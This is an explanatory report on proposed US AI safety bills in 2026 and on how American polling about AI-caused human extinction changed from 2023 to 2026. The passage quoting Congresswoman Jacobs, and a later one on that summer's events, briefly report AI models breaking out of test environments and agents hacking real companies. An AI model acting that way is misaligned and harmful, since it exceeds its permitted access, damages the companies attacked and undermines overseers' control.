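| Proposal | What it would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Unveiled in September |
| Lieu's bill | Require a "kill switch" | Introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Require government approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced in the Senate |
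| FRONTIER Act | Set up government evaluations with fewer detailed rules | Revised bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Require safety plans and incident reports, and allow emergency orders to stop a model | Discussion draft |

The last three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the MONITOR and SAFE AI acts the strongest and most comprehensive so far. They also note that none of the three would override stricter state laws, and consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The Senate had voted on Cruz's proposal to limit state regulation of AI only 17 months earlier.

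In her office's press release on the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Her Democratic colleague Don Beyer mentioned recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". The act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, did not base their case on a probability of extinction. The break-ins made it easier to argue for regulation, because people who think the chance of extinction is zero can still object to AI models hacking companies.

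The White House had also changed course, regardless of Trump's views on extinction. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, by requiring approval before release, would in effect make the administration's existing practice law. A White House group called the SI Force had also given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. In the same week, the National Security Agency urged immediate improvements to cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration may therefore have been responding mainly to computer security threats, which it could already see.

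## What the public believes, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters have been asking Americans about extinction from AI since at least the spring of 2023. On April 3 of that year, the online polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, so nearly half were at least somewhat concerned before most of the famous warnings. The pause letter had come out twelve days earlier, but Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google four weeks after the poll, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out eight weeks after it.

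### Concerned, likely or 15%

Pollsters mainly ask whether people are concerned about extinction, whether they think it likely, or what probability they would give it. The answers are not interchangeable. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may call extinction unlikely and still be very concerned because the outcome would be so bad.

Critics suspected that the first YouGov poll had frightened people into their answers, because an earlier question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11 that left out this wording, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. The result was the same, with 46% at least somewhat concerned. About 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity, and 10% thought it impossible.

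The answers about other causes show that people readily say they are concerned. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity. Concern also depended on whether the question named a cause. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% were concerned about the human race ending, but 66% then said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov attributed the difference to the same error that may have raised conference authors' estimates when a survey question named loss of control.

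People answer differently when they have to choose. On August 14–16, 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three causes most likely to bring about human extinction:

| Possible cause | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Picked among the likeliest, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
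| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

AI raised more concern than asteroids in 2023, but fewer people picked it in 2025. More people than the 16% who picked AI may think it could end humanity, because some might rank it fourth. Still, the 2025 result suggests that for many of the 46%, AI was one worry on a long list.

Few pollsters ask for a probability. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. This can happen when low answers cluster around one number and high answers are spread out. The median is about three times the 5% that conference authors gave in 2023 for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

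The 15% figure is not very reliable. In a 2023 study, members of the public gave far lower odds of extinction after seeing examples of other rare events. The figure is also hard to reconcile with a 2026 result, in which the public gave a 35% chance to an AI disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Taken literally, the two figures mean that AI is almost half as likely to kill everyone as to cause one such disaster. Different people answered about different periods, but the gap between the two probabilities should still be far wider.

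### The same question for three years

Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI are snapshots and that comparable figures over many years are rare. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few on this subject that a pollster has kept asking:

| Date | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
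| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern had fallen only slightly when YouGov (2023) asked again that November. It then dropped to a low point, which MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site, reported at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) found it rising again the following summer. The smaller polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so two of them need to differ by nearly six points to suggest a real change. Both the fall and the recovery were large enough to meet that threshold.

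Americans were about as concerned in spring 2026 as they had been three years earlier (YouGov, 2026), although AI had improved a great deal and many prominent people had warned about it. The share who were "not sure" rose from 13% to 18%.

Concern about extinction does not seem to come from ignorance of AI. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were at least somewhat concerned. Age may explain part of the gap between users and non-users. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned, compared with 30% of those over 65, and younger adults probably use AI more.

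### Liberals and conservatives

The total held steady, but liberals became more concerned than conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

It is hard to say when liberals changed their minds. About a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among them should add nearly five points to the national total. But the total in April 2026 was no higher than in April 2023. Much of the rise may have happened after April 2026, though sampling error or a fall among moderates could also explain the discrepancy.

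One possible reason for the split is who delivered the warnings. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Donald Trump's dismissal of the danger may also have influenced his supporters, although conservative concern stayed level rather than falling.

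The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from September 18–21 in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The gap was smaller in a Politico poll from the same month, in which 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Most people on both sides acknowledge some danger, but Democrats are more alarmed by it.

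Asking which of two rival candidates would do better at regulating AI mostly measures party loyalty, so the answers are weak evidence of whether Democrats and Republicans fear different things. Some researchers are nonetheless struck by how little AI divides the parties. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the question about Harris and Trump, Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

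### Before and after September 2026

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument from May 29 to June 3, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. The difference between these results does not by itself show that public opinion changed sharply within a year.

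Several pollsters asked about the danger in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation post and Evan Hubinger's reply on September 8. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the Politico poll, which Public First conducted online among 2,064 adults on September 13–15. In that poll, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. On September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

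Most of the swing in these results must come from differences between the polls. If the questions were equivalent, belief in extinction by AI would have halved in eight months and then more than doubled in less than four months. But answers to the question YouGov repeated never moved by more than ten points between April 2023 and April 2026.

Small changes in a question's wording do not always change the result. In April 2023 YouGov tested three versions of a question about pausing AI development, one of which included arguments from both sides, and support stayed between 57% and 61%. The polls of 2025 and 2026, however, offered different answers to choose from. A voter who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction would probably not call it "likely" in The Argument's poll, but could easily choose "moderate risk" in Politico's or "somewhat concerned" in Quinnipiac's, whose question also covers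 threats that humanity would survive.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, treated Politico's scale of risk as a measure of fear. The 63% who saw at least a moderate risk included 26% who saw a moderate one, and many of those were presumably not terrified. Excluding that 26% leaves 37%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

Many worried people also have a different danger in mind from the one Hubinger described. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

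None of these polls isolates the effect of the September statements. The best available comparison is a question Quinnipiac asked in both March and September, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. That suggests attitudes to AI did not suddenly collapse, but people can become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

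Attitudes toward AI had also begun to worsen before Coxon's post. A survey by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University found that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of becoming more positive, with the largest shift among young adults. Even a poll that asked an identically worded question about extinction in April and September could not easily separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of other events, because that summer AI agents broke into real companies and more than a thousand AI workers signed a letter about the pace of development.

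### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

An experiment can separate these influences because researchers randomly choose who sees a warning. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three such experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in all. They tested a common complaint, made by both Melanie Mitchell and critics of the pause letter, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

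Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another group headlines about its immediate effects on society, and a third group headlines about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

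This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so editors and lawmakers could still neglect discrimination while discussing extinction, even if readers cared about discrimination as much as before. Reading a few headlines is also very different from hearing about little else for two weeks, which might have a different effect.

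The experiments make it plausible that the September statements raised concern about extinction, at least for a while, but they cannot show by how much.

A 2026 survey measured the opinions of people before and after they attended a Harvard event on existential risk. The attendees had chosen to come, and they arrived far more worried than conference authors, so any change in their opinions is a poor guide to how someone who has never thought about the subject would respond.

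The public has mixed views of the AI leaders who warn of human extinction. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans said these leaders believe their own warnings, and 26% called the warnings marketing. People can think the leaders are sincere without thinking they are right, so this result does not show that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying", as Landymore concluded. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

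### Why so few voters put it first

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. So roughly two thirds of the voters who prioritized AI did not think it was likely to cause extinction.

In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give priority to protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told them that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He pictured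 self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35.

Theusch can imagine exactly how AI would change his life, but extinction is harder to picture. Jain and a colleague argue that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects themselves. They note that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI and machines have already replaced some human work. YouGov's spring 2026 poll also fits their argument. In it, 63% of Americans were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 54% about the loss of privacy, 45% about AI replacing jobs and 18% about the end of the human race.

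Voters may also see no way to act on the belief. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party is better at handling AI. A person who fears AI but expects both parties to handle it equally badly has little reason to let the issue decide their vote.

Another explanation is that many people have no settled belief about extinction. When a pollster asks them a question they have never considered, they give a reasonable-sounding answer and then forget about it. This would explain why the share who call extinction likely varies so much between polls. It explains the stability of YouGov's figure less well, though thousands of people can improvise different answers and still produce similar percentages each time.

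Voters can care a lot about AI and still care more about health care and the cost of living, so "don't care" in the title of Jain's article is too strong. Voters who rank AI low also support strict rules for it. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Engagious found that people supported the six policies it tested, including a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A politician who wants such rules may therefore gain little by first persuading voters that AI could kill them.

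### How people hear "10%"

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was not obviously higher than what many Americans already believed. The median respondent to a Rethink Priorities survey had given 15% by 2100. In April 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause. Hubinger's estimate probably alarmed people because his job was to make AI safe.

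The stated probability of extinction also resembled the percentages people usually hear about danger, which come from counting past cases. Fewer than one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal accident. A passenger told that a plane has a 10% chance of crashing will therefore conclude that it is at least 100,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary one, and that somebody has found a serious fault in it.

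A researcher's 10% probability of human extinction is only a rough estimate, and another researcher with the same information might say 2% or 40%. Nobody has measured the risk, because nobody has finished building the AI systems that might cause it.

The passenger has reason to be alarmed, but is wrong to think that somebody measured the 10%. If the engineers who built a plane disagreed about whether the chance of a crash was 2% or 40%, a sensible person would not fly until they knew more. Uncertainty about the number is a reason to investigate, and is reassuring only if there is reason to think the true risk is lower than the guess.
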